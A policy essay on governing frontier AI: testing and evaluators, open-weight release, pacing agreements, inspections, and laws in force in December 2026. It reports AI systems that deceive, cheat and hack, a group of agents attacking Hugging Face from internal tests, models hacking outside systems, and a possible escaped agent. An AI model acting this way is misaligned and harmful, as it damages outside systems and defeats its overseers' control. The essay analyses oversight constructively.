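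Amodei's model was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. But the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the plane after the second crash, and dozens of other countries did so before the FAA. A second regulator can catch problems the first one missed, at least when it does its own analysis.

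Private evaluators would compete for developers' business, and a developer with a dubious model could look for a lenient evaluator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage bonds. The government could assign evaluators to developers, and the industry could pay them through a common fund, so that developers would neither choose nor directly pay their own evaluators.

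An open-weight model needs a harder test than a closed one, because users can remove its protections. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "high" danger level. A testing law could require every developer to do the same before releasing a model's weights, and a developer whose model failed could still offer it to customers through its own service.

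Testing in one country also leaves out models from other countries. Amodei wrote in his July reply on the Anthropic site that effective testing would have to be global and include China. He thought China might agree, because AI-designed biological weapons would threaten it too. He saw testing as the right approach for today's models. But he expected that at some point, perhaps soon, the strongest AI would resemble nuclear material more than an airliner and need stricter rules, possibly nuclear-style control.

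### Giving defenders a head start

A test can also determine who gets a model first. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic chose which defenders got Claude Mythos Preview early, but their head start could last only until someone else released an equally good model without restrictions. A government could set the length of a head start if there were only one developer, but with eleven, it effectively depends on whichever developer is least willing to wait.

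In her 2025 essay "Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse", Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a new capability becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to use. She proposed preparing defenses during that time, because keeping the capability scarce forever would require increasingly intrusive controls as costs fell.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how quickly defenders work. If they fix a share *f* of the remaining weaknesses each month, the share left after *t* months is

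(1 − *f*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

Fixing 20% of the remaining weaknesses each month leaves 41% after four months, the average lag of open models, and 7% after a year. Fixing 50% a month leaves only 6% after four months. Large software companies might manage the faster rate, but hospitals with old equipment probably could not. A new vaccine takes longer than four months to reach most people even when everything goes well.

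Tiered release would lengthen the buffer for open-weight models. At first, users would reach the model only through the developer's service. Approved researchers could then study the weights on the developer's computers, and a wider group of vetted organizations could download them. The developer would publish the weights only if the earlier stages had revealed no serious danger, or once defenses were ready.

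OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the smallest model in February and the largest in November, and watching for misuse in between. In August, however, two master's students at Brown University released their own copy of the largest model, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous, so no harm came of it. But the students had shown that one developer cannot delay a capability for long by holding back a model that others can afford to reproduce.

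Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argued that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products depend on those models, and one flaw can affect them all. They would put many of the defenses outside the model. For example, a model writing a persuasive email cannot easily distinguish marketing from fraud, but the recipient's email service may detect a fake sender address.

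Their argument about single points of failure is strongest for outages and sudden withdrawals, when customers can move to another developer. It is weaker for blind spots, since models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. Unlike every other arrangement here, resilience does not need developers to cooperate. A hospital that keeps offline backups can restore its files whether the attacker's AI came from San Francisco, Beijing or a stolen hard drive. Its main weakness is that some harms, such as Amodei's engineered virus, leave little chance to recover.

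### Agreeing to slow down

"Pacing the Frontier", the July petition from AI company employees, is about the pace of "automated AI development", meaning AI systems that do AI research, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The petition contains no limit that a developer could break, so a developer gave up nothing by signing it.

In September, state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California asked the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and let third parties verify it, according to the California State Senate. In the letter that the New York State Assembly published, they asked for the framework to last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. That would be difficult to judge, because there is no agreed scale for safety to compare with capability benchmarks.

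In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps that same month. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Only the first step was a commitment Anthropic made alone.

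He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. Current models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study and correct this. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had also said the attack forced OpenAI to pause its training.

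An agreement among rival labs to delay their products could be illegal because it resembles a cartel. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued in June that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, while Anthropic wanted to help build the means for a credible pause. The two positions are compatible, since a government can order or authorize a slowdown that companies could not arrange among themselves.

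On November 30, Amodei (2026) made the proposals more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. The speed limit would be a waiting period before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for the law, and Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

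If building the next model takes *c* days and the wait is *w* days, progress continues at

*c* / (*c* + *w*)

of its earlier speed, provided that the developer can do nothing useful while it waits.

| Days to build the next model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 60 | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 14% | 10% |

A fixed wait hardly affects today's long development cycles but would greatly slow a runaway process, so it is well suited to the danger Amodei describes. Anthropic's 14-day wait is mostly a demonstration, and any wait would slow a developer less in practice because the developer would keep working with its older models in the meantime.

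Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, without a promise from its rivals. The delay did not obviously hurt the company. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, whereas AI stocks had fallen after the September calls for a general slowdown.

### Who would check

The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a June statement by Anthropic that a real slowdown would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. If eleven developers all inspected one another, they would need 110 inspections (11 × 10), while a single body that all of them trusted could do the same job with eleven.

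The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could become such a body. They would check whether a company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic has begun working with some. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside large banks. But Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 and did not force the bank to fix them in time. If AI evaluators can only report violations, someone else will have to enforce the rules.

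Inspectors could also work without the special chips and software that many treaty plans rely on. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's frontier labs, with wide physical access and permission to read internal messages and work logs. If each developer needed 50 inspectors, eleven developers would need 550, who would cost little compared with a data center.

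An inspector who can read a lab's work logs can also learn its methods, so each government would be showing the other's experts what it most wants to protect. Inspectors could still miss a secret project elsewhere, so they would also need a way to find large data centers. Inspection is most plausible for a short list of known companies and would be hopeless for the thousands of organizations that can alter a downloaded model.

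### A developer that does not sign

Suppose the signatories slow to a fraction *s* of their former speed, while a rival *L* months behind them continues as before. Each month, the signatories fall 1 − *s* months behind their old schedule, so the rival catches up after

*L* / (1 − *s*) months.

A rival four months behind the signatories catches up in 16 months if they slow to three-quarters of their former speed, and in eight months if they slow to half. In both cases, the signatories are by then four months behind their old schedule. Once the rival takes the lead, slowing further no longer delays the frontier. Leaders who slow down alone can therefore delay the most capable AI by about as long as their lead, however much they slow down. Four months is far less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

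Distillation changes the result, because a rival that depends on the leaders' models slows down with them. If a fraction *d* of its progress comes from copying the leaders, the possible delay grows to

*L* / (1 − *d*).

If half of China's progress comes from copying, a four-month lead gives the United States eight months to slow down before China catches up. Limits on chip exports could also lengthen the lead, which is why Amodei wants to keep them while seeking an agreement with China. But the limits give China a reason to see the slowdown as an American plan to stay ahead.

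A rival that publishes its weights causes more trouble than one that sells a closed service. A government can block a foreign service or fine the company that runs it, but once weights are public, anyone can run them without the developer's help. Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, partly because attackers would ignore the ban. Customers who wanted the strongest model might also switch to the open one, which would give the signatories a commercial reason to abandon the agreement.

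The signatories would still benefit from extra safety work on their own models, which might otherwise cause the next incident. Defenders could also use the open model. But an agreement among American companies cannot keep a dangerous capability from attackers for long if a developer in Beijing can build a model with that capability and is willing to release it openly. To prevent that, China has to agree too, or its developers have to decide for their own reasons to keep their most dangerous models closed.

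### What is in force in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest binding powers over frontier developers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, order changes and restrict their sale. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers foreign developers that offer models in Europe, but it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Act may therefore not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began during internal tests and involved an unreleased prototype.

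The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the three companies agreed in May to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry before release. In June, President Trump ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews, and they finished it by August 1, Semafor reported.

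The White House did not plan to publish that framework, and only a select group of companies would know the details, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Secrecy might stop developers from training models to pass the tests, but it also means that newcomers cannot prepare for them and outsiders cannot tell whether they are strict. A standard for many developers needs published rules, even if the test questions stay private.

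On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether it works, and independent directors oversee the rest. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Three of the four layers depend on the company taking such warnings seriously.

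All five American frontier developers signed the accord, and no Chinese developer did. The companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the accord created no legal requirements. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require frontier developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass a federal law, though the White House might resist it, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

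China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023, under rules that deal largely with content. Its economic planning agency announced on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, the news site ifeng reported. How these plans affect the spread of dangerous capabilities will depend on whether they cover the publication of model weights.

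In September, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as Amodei noted with approval in November. The hotline could keep one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It would not limit what either country's developers may train or publish.
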